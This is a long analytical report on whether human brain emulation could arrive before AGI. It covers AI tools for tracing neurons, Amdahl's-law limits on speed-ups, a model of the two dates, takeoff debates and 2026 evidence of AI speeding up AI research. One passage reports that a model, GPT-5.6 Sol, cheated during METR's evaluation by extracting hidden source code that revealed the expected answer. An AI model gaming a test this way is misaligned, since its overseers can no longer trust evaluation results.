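Caviola and Saad's respondents expected investors to keep choosing AI over brain simulation, whose large past projects had disappointed. If AI stalled, some of that money and talent might move to emulation, which might then slow down less than AI. The size of this effect is hard to estimate, and it would have to make up for the lack of better AI tools.

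Forecasters asked directly which will come first give emulation very little chance. Metaculus' *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI* asks whether a viable, sane emulated human will exist before any other digital intelligence that matches most or all core human abilities. In October 2025, 434 forecasters put the probability at 1.3%. The question excludes futures in which neither exists by 2060. With the same exclusion, the calculation using the fast AGI forecast gives about 9% with Sandberg's emulation dates and 3% with the neuroscientists'. The Metaculus forecasters may give a lower figure because they expect emulation late, think the two dates are linked, or both.

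Caviola and Saad's median respondent gave a 15% chance that the first digital mind, defined as a computer system with subjective experience, would be a brain simulation. That could happen even if AGI arrived decades before the first emulation, because an AGI that felt nothing would not count as a digital mind.

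## Can AI below human level speed up brain science?

AI has already made one stage of brain emulation, tracing neurons, many times faster. It has helped much less with recording living brains or finding out how synapses change. The total time AI can save depends largely on how long those slower stages would still take.

### Tracing neurons

In 2023 a mouse connectome looked too expensive to produce, mainly because people would have to correct the tracing software's mistakes. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimated that this might take about 100,000 person-years. Proofreaders look for split errors, which break one neuron into several pieces, and merge errors, which join pieces of different neurons.

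PATHFINDER, an AI system that Google Research released in May 2025, avoids many of these mistakes before human proofreading begins. It divides the image into fragments of neurons and proposes ways to join them. A neural network trained on thousands of human-checked neurons then scores how realistic each joined shape would be, based on features such as branching and curvature. On axons from mouse cortex, its error rate was about a tenth of the previous best. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a reported 84-fold increase in proofreading speed on high-quality images.

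Dividing Wellcome's estimate of $7–21 billion for proofreading by 80 gives about $90–260 million. But later figures from Google suggest a smaller saving. Januszewski and Rieger (2026), in *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*, describe adding millions of computer-generated neuron shapes to PATHFINDER's training data. This reduced errors by 4.4%, which they say would save 157 person-years of proofreading on a whole mouse brain. If the work falls in proportion to the errors, the total before this improvement was:

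157 ÷ 0.044 = about 3,600 person-years

Schons gives PATHFINDER's speed as 67,200 cubic microns an hour, which leads to nearly the same answer. At that rate, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take 7.4 million hours, or 3,700 working years of 2,000 hours. The 84-fold gain is probably measured against a higher estimate of the original work than Wellcome's.

| Estimate for a mouse brain | Proofreading | Cost at Wellcome's rates |
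|---|---|---|
| Wellcome, 2023 | 100,000 person-years | $7–21 billion |
| Wellcome's figure divided by 80 | 1,250 person-years | $90–260 million |
| Implied by Google's 2026 figures | 3,600 person-years | $250–750 million |

Even on the less favourable estimate, finishing proofreading in five years would take about 720 full-time proofreaders instead of 20,000, which is a large team but smaller than some that governments have paid for.

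Other tools show smaller gains. In *Autoproof*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a model on people's corrections to the male fly connectome. They found that it could have achieved 90% of the value of one proofreading procedure at 80% less cost. It also automatically attached 200,000 loose fragments, which would have taken a person four years, but this made the map's connections only 1.3 percentage points more complete. *Probe-EM* (2026) reports a 33.4% cut in proofreading time. These results come from different tasks and starting points, so they can't be multiplied together to get a total speedup.

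Each round of human corrections also gives developers more training data, so the tools should keep improving. But *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) acknowledges that verifying and annotating a fly brain still takes years of human effort, and a mouse brain has hundreds of times as many neurons.

### Labelling neurons before tracing them

E11 Bio's PRISM method makes neurons easier to tell apart. In *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context* (2025), Park, Sheridan and colleagues injected a mouse's hippocampus with a mixture of viruses, each carrying the gene for one of 18 protein tags. Each neuron picked up a random subset of the viruses and made the matching tags, which filled the cell. Since each tag can be present or absent, there are 2¹⁸ − 1 = 262,143 possible combinations, or barcodes, excluding the one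 with no tags.

The team expanded the postmortem brain tissue to five times its normal size, then repeatedly stained it with antibodies, photographed it and washed it. The software first separated touching neurons whose barcodes differed, which let it trace about four times as far before making an error. It then rejoined nearby fragments with matching barcodes, which roughly doubled that distance and produced the eightfold improvement described earlier.

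The gains reported for PATHFINDER and PRISM can't be compared directly. PATHFINDER's 84-fold figure is for human proofreading speed on electron microscope images, whereas E11 Bio measured how much farther its software could trace a neuron without error using barcodes than using a single fluorescent colour. A longer error-free distance also doesn't reduce human work by the same factor. In the first step, where the distance quadrupled, the number of corrections needed fell by only about half, from 1,466 to 690.

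PRISM has an advantage when tissue is missing. Technicians sometimes lose or damage a section, and software can't follow a neuron across the gap by shape alone. *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) reports that nobody has traced neurons through even one millimetre of sliced tissue in all three dimensions, and a mouse brain would require tracing about 500 times that volume. Matching barcodes could reconnect neurons on either side of a gap. Tests with simulated gaps suggest that this might work over hundreds of microns, but the chance of confusing two neurons with similar barcodes rises with distance. In the pilot study, 80% of cells had a unique barcode.

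AI could also help make the barcodes. E11 Bio hopes to use AI protein design to increase the number of tags from 18 to 30, which would give about a billion combinations, enough for every cell in a mouse brain. Giving each of the human brain's 86 billion neurons a different barcode would take at least 37 tags, and more in practice, because neurons acquire tags at random.

A more basic problem for human emulation is that the viruses have to reach the neurons while the brain is alive. Someone who wanted to be emulated would need gene delivery throughout the brain before death, while PATHFINDER could in principle work on an unmodified donated brain.

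E11 Bio's progress has also been slower than planned. In *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, Payne (2024) aimed to publish the pilot study in early 2025, increase the imaged volume about tenfold each year, and be ready for a whole mouse brain within five years. The study came out in late September 2025. Five tenfold increases from a hundredth of a cubic millimetre would be enough for a mouse brain, but each has to happen on schedule.

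RNA barcodes are another way to label neurons. *RNA barcodes enable high-speed mapping of connections in the brain* (Touchstone, 2026) describes a study that used them to map connections among thousands of mouse neurons. RNA barcodes can vary much more than protein tags, but they don't fill the cell, so they can't show its full shape.

### Predicting what neurons do

*ZAPBench* (2025) released the two-hour recording of the zebrafish larva described earlier so that modellers can test their predictions of brain activity against it. The task is to predict about half a minute of activity from what came just before. The first AI models did better than naive baselines but left room for improvement. In *Forecasting Whole-Brain Neuronal Activity from Volumetric Video* (2025), a model that worked directly from the three-dimensional video beat models that first reduced it to one brightness trace per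 neuron.

The main benefit so far is a common test that lets researchers compare ideas quickly. As with BAAIWorm, a good match wouldn't show that a model works the way the brain does. The larva's wiring diagram should help researchers test whether knowing the connections improves the predictions. Google has released a preliminary dataset combining the larva's wiring and activity, but as of September 2026 the fully proofread map was not yet available.

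AI models of the mouse visual cortex have already helped show how its neurons are connected. In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, researchers used a network trained on recordings of neural activity to predict how neurons would respond to videos the mouse had never seen. This let them study the neurons' preferences long after the mouse had died. They found that neurons with similar responses were more likely to be connected.

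But to see which neurons were connected, the team needed accurate reconstructions of their axons, which people had to correct by hand. They fully proofread 84 neurons and partly proofread another 64. Software called NEURD could handle many of the dendrites, the branches that receive signals. The team could run as many virtual experiments as it liked, but the slow work on axons limited how many neurons it could compare.

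Better maps may also help with learning, the least understood part of emulation. In a study led by Columbia University, researchers combined the wiring of part of an elephantnose fish's hindbrain with other information to produce what Januszewski and Jain call the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far. The circuit has a specialised job in processing signals, so researchers can learn little from it about how people form memories of their lives. But the study suggests that faster tracing can speed up research on update rules.

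### Designing and running experiments

AI can now improve some laboratory procedures with little human help. *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes how OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected the language model GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory. GPT-5 proposed mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, robots tested them, and the results went back to GPT-5. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the protein cost 40% less to make. People still had to handle reagents and improve the procedures, and the test covered only one protein.

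This was a good task for AI because each experiment was small, cheap and easy to score, and the robots could run thousands at once. Much of brain science lacks these advantages. Schons notes that the zebrafish team needed hundreds of attempts to record one larva's brain activity and then scan the same brain. An AI that suggested better settings might have reduced that number, but every attempt would still have required a live fish, careful handling and time at the microscope.

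AI advice also improves people's laboratory work less than the models' scores on biology exams might suggest. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks. Of those who could use language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Newer models may do better, and expert neuroscientists would use them differently. Still, the trial supports Schons's view that much of the skill needed for brain emulation comes from years of hands-on training.

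### The case for a tenfold speed-up

Dario Amodei makes the best-known optimistic case in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He thinks much of this progress comes from a small number of discoveries, often new tools for measuring or changing living things, and that a larger number of talented researchers could make them sooner. One of his examples is CRISPR, which is part of the bacterial immune system. Scientists had known about it since the 1980s, but took about 25 more years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

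Expansion microscopy fits his argument well. The gel is similar to the absorbent material in nappies, which was in everyday use for decades before researchers had the idea of expanding a brain with it in 2015. That gave them a possible alternative to buying thousands of electron microscopes. An AI that found a few more ideas like this could help emulation much more than one that made existing methods slightly faster.

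Schons doubts that large gains in some steps will add up to a similar gain for the whole project. Emulation takes dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve handling tissue at a pace set by chemistry and physics. Equipment is expensive, and work on human brains raises ethical questions that take time to resolve. New discoveries could also add work.

Amodei accepts that experiments take time, data can be scarce and human institutions can be slow, but he expects AI to overcome many of these limits eventually. His forecast assumes AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, which would be AGI on many definitions, so it isn't a direct estimate of what less capable AI could do before AGI.

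### Why the slowest part sets the limit

Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering, makes Schons's objection more precise. Suppose a fraction f of a project can't be hurried, and AI makes the rest k times faster. The project as a whole then becomes faster by:

Overall speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f) / k)

As k grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up can never exceed 1/f. If 30% of the work can't be hurried, the limit is 1/0.3, or about 3.3 times. Making the other 70% ten times faster gives an overall speed-up of 2.7 times, and making it a hundred times faster gives only 3.26.

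The 2023 plan for a mouse connectome is close to this example. It allowed up to 17 years, of which about five (roughly 30%) were for imaging with 20 electron microscopes. If the stages ran one after another and AI made everything except the imaging 80 times faster, the project would finish in a little over five years, about 3.2 times faster than planned.

The same is true of costs. Payne breaks the Wellcome estimate down into $300 million for imaging, $800 million for aligning the images and tracing them automatically, and $7–21 billion for proofreading. If proofreading became 80 times cheaper, the total would fall from $8–22 billion to about $1.2–1.4 billion, making the whole project only 7 to 16 times cheaper. Even if proofreading were free, the project would still cost $1.1 billion.

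Payne expects a 100-fold reduction in cost because he also expects expansion microscopy to cost a tenth as much as electron microscopy, and automatic tracing to become 10 to 100 times cheaper. On Wellcome's figures, that would bring the cost of a mouse connectome to about $80–220 million, in line with Schons's estimates. But much of the imaging saving would come from cheaper microscopes rather than AI. E11 Bio suggests combining its barcodes with tools such as PATHFINDER, but its pilot study didn't test this.

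The 30% isn't fixed either. With 40 microscopes instead of 20, the imaging would take about two and a half years. Money can shorten any step that a project can divide among more machines or people, but it does less for steps that have to happen in sequence. Neurons grown from stem cells, for example, take up to three months to mature, however many dishes a laboratory buys. If the experiment turns out to have measured the wrong thing, the next batch of neurons takes just as long. AI could help by choosing better experiments, so that researchers need fewer rounds.

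Amodei's tenfold speed-up is possible only if no more than 10% of the work can't be sped up. If the share were 30%, 50 to 100 years of progress would take at least 15 to 30 years. Nobody knows the share for human emulation. The mouse figure covers only wiring, which AI has helped most, and leaves out the recording and learning experiments that modellers would also need. A human project might therefore have a larger share of slow work, unless researchers find a way to avoid some of it.

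AI could reduce the imaging needed for brain emulation by finding that some molecular labels predict others. Schons warns that modellers might need hundreds of labels to predict how a neuron behaves. At six labels per pass, 300 labels would take 50 passes over the brain. For a human brain, that would be 800,000 microscope-years, even at the hoped-for 16,000 per pass. If AI analysis showed that 24 labels were enough to predict the rest, four passes would be enough. But researchers would first have to measure all 300 labels in smaller brains, and then check that models built from the shorter list still behaved like the animals.

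## Does faster AI progress lengthen or shorten the window?

Faster AI progress would give brain researchers better tools sooner, but it would also bring AGI closer, probably by much more than it would bring emulation closer. In that case, the window before AGI would shrink or never open. A small model, whose inputs are all illustrative, shows why.

### A model of the two dates

Let D be the number of years emulation would take at today's pace, and u the number of years until AI becomes useful for the work. From then on, a share s of the remaining work can't be hurried, and AI makes the rest a times faster. The number of years until emulation arrives is:

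u + (D − u)(s + (1 − s)/a)

The last bracket is Amdahl's law again. It gives the fraction of the original time that the remaining work takes with AI's help.

Suppose emulation would take 22 years at today's pace, which roughly matches Schons's optimistic date in the late 2040s. AI becomes useful in two years, 30% of the work can't be hurried, and AI makes the rest five times faster. The fraction is then 0.3 + 0.7/5 = 0.44, so the 20 years of work still left take only 8.8 years:

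2 + 20 × 0.44 = 10.8 years

If AGI is due in 14 years, there is a window of 3.2 years.

Now suppose AI progress doubles in speed. AI becomes useful in one year instead of two, and AGI arrives in seven years instead of 14:

1 + 21 × 0.44 = 10.2 years

AGI now comes first, by about three years. Doubling the speed of AI progress halves the entire wait for AGI, bringing it forward by seven years. Emulation arrives only 0.56 years sooner, because the doubling just gives its researchers AI's help a year earlier. With that help, they finish what would have been a year's work in 0.44 years.

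With these inputs, a much smaller speedup, of about a third over the expected pace, would also be enough to eliminate the window. If AI progress ran at half speed instead, AI would become useful in four years and AGI would arrive in 28. Emulation would take 11.9 years, about a year longer than before, and the window would grow to 16 years.

If A is the number of years until AGI, the window is:

(A − u) − (D − u)(s + (1 − s)/a)

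The window is the interval between useful AI and AGI, minus the time needed to finish the brain research with AI's help. A longer interval therefore makes emulation more likely to come first. Each extra year between useful AI and AGI adds a full year to the window. If the interval stays the same but useful AI arrives a year later, the window grows by only 0.44 years, because researchers work without AI's help during that year.

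### How much AI would have to help

Faster AI progress could also produce better tools, so a fivefold speed-up may be too low. But if AI sped up the work that can be hurried by a factor of ten, emulation would still take 8.8 years in the fast case. Even if AI did that work instantly, emulation would take 7.3 years and AGI would still arrive first, because the other 30% of the work can't be hurried.

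Both inputs vary across the table. In the third column, useful AI arrives in two years and AGI in 14. In the fourth, useful AI arrives in one year and AGI in seven.

| Share that can't be hurried | Speed-up of the rest | Years to emulation, AGI in 14 | Years to emulation, AGI in 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 times | 13.0 | 12.6 |
| 10% | 5 times | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| 10% | 10 times | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| 30% | 2 times | 15.0 | 14.7 |
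| 30% | 5 times | 10.8 | 10.2 |
| 30% | 10 times | 9.4 | 8.8 |
| 50% | 2 times | 17.0 | 16.8 |
| 50% | 5 times | 14.0 | 13.6 |
| 50% | 10 times | 13.0 | 12.6 |

When AGI is 14 years away, emulation comes first in six of the nine rows and ties in one. When AGI is seven years away, emulation comes first in only two, and in one of those by about six weeks. For emulation to arrive before AGI, AI has to make the remaining brain research about 1.7 times faster overall if AGI is 14 years away, and 3.5 times faster if it is seven years away.

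The outcome depends as much on the starting estimate as on the speed-up. Sandberg's median date of 2064 implies 38 years of work left. Emulation would then take 17.8 years even with AI's help, and AGI would come first even without any doubling. With the other original inputs unchanged, emulation would arrive before an AGI 14 years away only if it needs less than about 29 years of work at today's pace.

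The model also assumes that AI's help starts at full strength in a single year. In reality, that help grows gradually, and AI already speeds up the tracing of neurons. If AI gave the full fivefold speed-up only shortly before AGI, these results would be too favourable to emulation.

### A plateau, a smooth rise or a sudden jump

The same inputs give very different results depending on the path AI takes to human level.

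| Path of AI progress | Useful AI | AGI | Emulation | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau below human level | Year 1 | Year 20 | Year 10.2 | Emulation, by 9.8 years |
| Smooth rise | Year 2 | Year 14 | Year 10.8 | Emulation, by 3.2 years |
| Smooth rise at twice the speed | Year 1 | Year 7 | Year 10.2 | AGI, by 3.2 years |
| Sudden jump | Year 13 | Year 14 | Year 17.0 | AGI, by 3.0 years |

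A plateau is the best case for emulation. AI soon becomes good enough to help, then stays below human level for almost two decades. Bouchard was hoping for a long period like this. In the sudden-jump scenario, brain researchers work for 13 years with little help, then get only one year of useful AI before AGI arrives. Emulation would still come before AGI only if the jump came very late. For example, if the jump came in year 30, researchers would already have finished an emulation on their own in year 22.

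For a fixed AGI date, then, a gradual approach is much better than a jump, but it may also change the date. A gradual approach is usually called a "slow takeoff", a term people define in different ways. AI Impacts compares two definitions. Bostrom's slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output currently takes about 25 years to double, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would involve much faster growth than today's, and it could be over in less than a decade.

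A smooth takeoff could also start sooner. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, Raemon weakly expects a smooth takeoff to finish earlier in calendar time than a sharp one. In a smooth takeoff, developers use each generation of AI to help build the next, while in a sharp one, AI contributes little to AI research until near the end. If that early help moved AGI from year 14 to year 7, emulation would be about as far behind as it would be after a sudden jump to AGI in year 14.

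*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* makes a case for accepting that trade, setting out the reasoning for a view associated with Sam Altman of OpenAI. It argues that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, and that starting early makes a slow, continuous takeoff more likely. In the model above, giving up a year before AI becomes useful helps emulation if it adds more than 0.44 of a year to the interval that follows, but speeding up AI usually shortens that interval too.

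Even a gradual takeoff may be too short to complete a brain emulation before AGI. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes Tom Davidson's forecast of about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. If AI became a major help to brain science only at the 20% mark, researchers could do about 6.8 years of work at today's pace in those three years, so they would need to be most of the way to an emulation when the period began.

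### Christiano and Yudkowsky

In 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano argued about whether there will be a long period of powerful AI that still falls short of AGI. Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, expects the last stage before AGI to be very fast.

Christiano argues that people will have slightly worse AI before they have incredibly intelligent AI, and that the slightly worse AI will already transform the world. Companies look for ways to make their products more useful, so they are unlikely to overlook a simple change that would bring a huge improvement. He also expects AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is great at it, and progress to speed up gradually. If he is right, brain researchers might get years of very strong help from AI.

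Yudkowsky thinks an AI could have 95% of the technology needed for a breakthrough but almost none of the breakthrough's effects. He notes that chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery but have never built anything like a nuclear plant. He also compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron produces on average 0.999 new ones and grows without limit if it produces 1.001. He says mediocre self-improvement may come before great self-improvement, but perhaps by only a month or an hour. That would leave no time to develop brain emulation in between.

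Christiano replies that the chimpanzee comparison is misleading because evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas AI companies are trying to build useful systems. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* finds this convincing and gives the comparison little weight. It also questions the nuclear analogy, because any AI that helps programmers work faster already speeds up AI research, apparently without having to cross a threshold first. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

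*Superintelligence 6*, a post from a reading group on Bostrom's book, uses a calculation to show how weak this feedback can be at first. If Google made its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spent 0.5% of their work time searching, the company's work would speed up by only 0.05%. The feedback becomes strong when a product does most of the work of improving itself, a point Bostrom calls crossover. Progress could be smooth for years before crossover and very fast afterwards, which partly matches what each of them expects.

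Yudkowsky notes that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would achieve little, because design is no longer what delays vaccines. This is especially a problem for emulation because brain science has slow steps too. It might get only part of the benefit from AI, even if Christiano is right that powerful AI will arrive in stages.

Their dispute is partly about economic growth, which is a poor measure for this purpose. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that AI could improve gradually but have little effect on the whole economy until just before it became transformative, because the tasks it couldn't do would limit total output. It could still be very useful to a few laboratories during that time, as Google's neuron-tracing software has been.

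### How fast AI improved in 2026

The best evidence of AI speeding up its own development comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the company's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had made about two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year, which is close to the doubling in the model above.

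METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On a crude reading, if progress went from one unit a year to two and AI supplied 0.8 of the extra unit, AI would be responsible for about 40% of all progress, not far short of Bostrom's crossover.

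The doubling is much less certain than the confidence interval suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. The scores mostly come from tasks with clear answers. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

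In the model, an acceleration of 1.1 would still leave emulation about two years ahead of AGI, while 1.4 would put it about six months behind. But the model's AGI date is invented, and forecasters may already have allowed for AI research speeding up. Halving the time until their predicted dates because of METR's finding could count the same acceleration twice.

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considers this very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and pointed to problems with the sample size, the framing and people's ability to judge such gains. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as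 in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstates the real gain.

If workers really were 12 times as productive but the company progressed only twice as fast, Amdahl's law would imply that AI couldn't speed up about 45% of the work. That estimate deserves little weight because the 12 is so unreliable. Still, if AI can't speed up close to half of AI research, even though most of the experiments run on computers, 30% looks optimistic as the equivalent share for brain emulation.

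Brain research may also benefit less from the same tools. If AI immediately doubled the pace of AI research and of everything in brain research that can be sped up, then with the original inputs, AGI would arrive in seven years and emulation in 14.3.

### Evidence that progress is slower than it looks

METR's best-known measure is the task horizon, the length of task an AI can complete with a given reliability, usually 50% or 80%. Length is measured by how long the task would take a person. The measure has become harder to use as models have improved. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities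 most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that extrapolations from these horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google, where work is messier than a benchmark and the tasks AI can handle are far shorter. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts imply. Naam says Anthropic hasn't published comparable data, so his evidence and METR's come largely from different companies. Naam and METR could both be right, since a model can improve twice as fast on well-defined tasks and still struggle with real research.

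If Naam is right, AGI may be further away, but AI will also be less help with the messy work of brain science. The model suggests this would still favour emulation, because brain researchers would have much more time. Suppose AI isn't useful for five years, then only doubles the speed of the work that can be hurried, and AGI takes 25 years. Emulation arrives in about 16 years, nine years before AGI.

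New benchmarks also show large gaps in what AI can do. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) created *GDPx* to test models on difficult work in fields including biology, chip design and AI self-improvement, and the best model scored 12%. But they designed the test to be hard for the leading models, so a low score at launch is weak evidence about how long these gaps will last.

There is little sign of a plateau so far. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eight times by about May 2026. Growth sped up partly because Anthropic, which had been growing ten times a year compared with OpenAI's three to four, became a larger share of the total. Revenue pays for more computing power, though it doesn't measure intelligence.

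There has been no obvious sudden jump either. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 162 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Astra led in mathematics but trailed Fable in software engineering. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The company says it scored 5.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). These frequent, moderate improvements are closer to Christiano's picture than to Yudkowsky's, although Yudkowsky also expects progress to look steady until the jump.

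Some people think AGI has more or less arrived. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested in September that people might look back on GPT-6 Astra as the model that marked AGI's creation. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar environments, but 62.7% with neutral software around it. The article also reports that the test's organisers don't regard a top score as proof of AGI. If Brockman were right, the window would have closed before anyone had emulated even a worm.

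AI progress in 2026 most resembles the smooth, accelerating rise, which is bad for emulation. A plateau could still come. METR saw no major bottleneck likely to stop progress over the following 12 months but said it wasn't confident in that, and governments or companies could choose to hold AI below human level. Without a plateau, the interval could be very short. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi says a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. Even if it arrives five years later than that, brain researchers with the fivefold help assumed above could do only about 14 years' worth of today's work in the six years before then.

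## If AGI comes first, could emulation still arrive in time to help?

If AGI did most of the research, the first human brain emulation might arrive about six months to several years after AGI. Superintelligence could easily arrive sooner. Even an emulation that arrived before superintelligence would be slow and very expensive compared with the AI already running by then.

The most detailed estimates come from the sceptical 2026 memo that supplied the earlier arithmetic on scanning. PulseAugur's *Whole brain emulation unlikely to aid AI transition, study finds* lists the memo's author as djbinder, a LessWrong user. djbinder says the ideas are all their own, but that Claude wrote most of the appendices, which contain the detailed calculations. All the figures are rough. Seth Herd, who had wished for citations on this question in 2023, commented that the memo was correct and important but that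 almost nobody was reading it, so its estimates have probably had little scrutiny.

### What AGI can't hurry

AGI could do almost all of the analysis without waiting for people, including tracing and checking neurons, designing experiments and writing better simulation software. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 online dialogue, discussed the order in which these gains might come. The participants were Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart, an organiser called jacobjacob, and davidad, who had proposed a plan for uploading people before 2040. Image analysis, which AI has been speeding up since 2017, would come first, followed by modelling how neurons behave, getting more data out of each image, and designing better microscopes. Running the factories would come last, because an AI that could plan production and handle every breakdown without people would be close to superintelligent.

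The rest of the work is physical, and much of it has to happen in order. Researchers would need at least two batches of lab-grown neurons, one to work out the update rules and another to check them, and AGI couldn't make the neurons mature any faster. Researchers would then scan a mouse, emulate it and compare the emulation with real mice. If they had stained for the wrong molecules or got a rule wrong, they would have to start again with another mouse.

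No one sensible would destroy a human brain before then. Each cubic millimetre would take four or five days to process, mostly because gels need time to set and chemicals need time to soak in. Technicians could process many blocks at once, but preparing the tissue would still take several weeks, however much equipment they had.

| Step | Months if nearly everything works | Months if it goes slowly |
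|---|---|---|
| Growing neurons and finding the update rules | 3 | 12 |
| Scanning, emulating and testing mice | 2 | 4 |
| Preparing and scanning a human brain | 2 | 4 |
| **Total** | **7** | **20** |

djbinder puts the very optimistic total at about six months, which is slightly less than the steps add up to, and thinks it could easily take more than a year. Elsewhere the memo is more pessimistic, with emulation arriving several years after AGI and probably not several months after. A cautious project might also test monkeys before people, which the table leaves out.

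A more serious problem is that the schedule assumes superintelligent AI has already removed every obstacle that isn't physical, when AI in the window before superintelligence would be less capable than that. Ordinary AGI would probably need more attempts. If everything took 50% longer, the delay would be about 10 to 30 months, and a two-year takeoff might end before the emulation was ready.

Building the equipment could add to the delay. A three-month scan would need about 64,000 fast microscopes of a kind nobody has built yet, far more than manufacturers could supply at their present rate. To save time, a project would have to build most of them during the neuron experiments, before anyone knew which molecules the microscopes had to detect.

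### Possible shortcuts

Simulating synapses molecule by molecule could replace some experiments on living neurons. One recent simulation tracked about 1,000 molecules in a single dendritic spine, a tiny bump on a neuron that receives signals. Simulating ten seconds of activity took about ten days on one supercomputer node, and learning takes minutes or hours. djbinder estimates that one useful simulated measurement would cost $20,000 to $2 million, compared with $30 to $100 in a laboratory. Each simulation would give more information, because researchers could see every molecule at every moment. AGI might also find much cheaper methods. But researchers would still have to grow at least one batch of real neurons to check the simulations.

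Researchers could also practise on organoids, small clumps of human neurons grown in a dish. They could record a whole organoid while it was alive, slice and scan it, and see whether they could reproduce the recorded activity from the scan. This would test the scanning methods more quickly than working with a mouse. But an organoid doesn't behave, so researchers couldn't use one to test whether an emulation behaves properly or remembers what it has learned.

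X-rays from a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, might avoid the need for so many microscopes. davidad estimated that 300 synchrotron beamlines could scan a human brain in ten years for $3 billion, if researchers made the method ten times faster. At the same rate, finishing in one year would take 3,000 beamlines and $30 billion. djbinder is much less hopeful and says a finer X-ray method, so far tested only on specks of tissue, would take millions of years at its present speed. davidad's method is faster because it uses coarser images of tissue already swollen in a gel.

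X-rays also reveal few kinds of molecule. They would be enough only if modellers could infer a synapse's receptors from its shape and the type of cell, and davidad thought there was about a 70% chance that proteins in the neurons' membranes would be an obstacle to his plan.

Work done before AGI might save time too. djbinder expects little from this, guessing that $600 million spent across the whole field in the ten years before AGI would shorten the later delay by two months. The update rules are the most useful thing to work on early, but they are also the hardest to solve without very capable AI, and an early mouse map might leave out molecules that turn out to matter. Two months looks too low for the best case, though, because if a mouse emulation that could learn already existed when AGI arrived, much of the work in the first two rows of the table would be finished. Schons thinks a convincing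 mouse emulation is possible in the 2030s, although his forecast doesn't require it to be able to learn for long.

### What it would take to run one mind

In the more detailed of the two models that Zanichelli and colleagues analysed, the program updates every neuron and synapse 10,000 times a second. Nearly all the work is in the synapses:

170 trillion synapses × 8 operations × 10,000 updates = about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

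This was the basis for the earlier comparison with the Colossus supercomputer. But AI chips reach their highest speeds by multiplying large, dense tables of numbers, and the scattered connections of a brain don't fit that pattern. At the slower speed the chips would reach on a brain model, the model would need about 209,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. Moving the data would be an even bigger problem, and djbinder thinks a simple version of the program would need 400,000 to a million chips.

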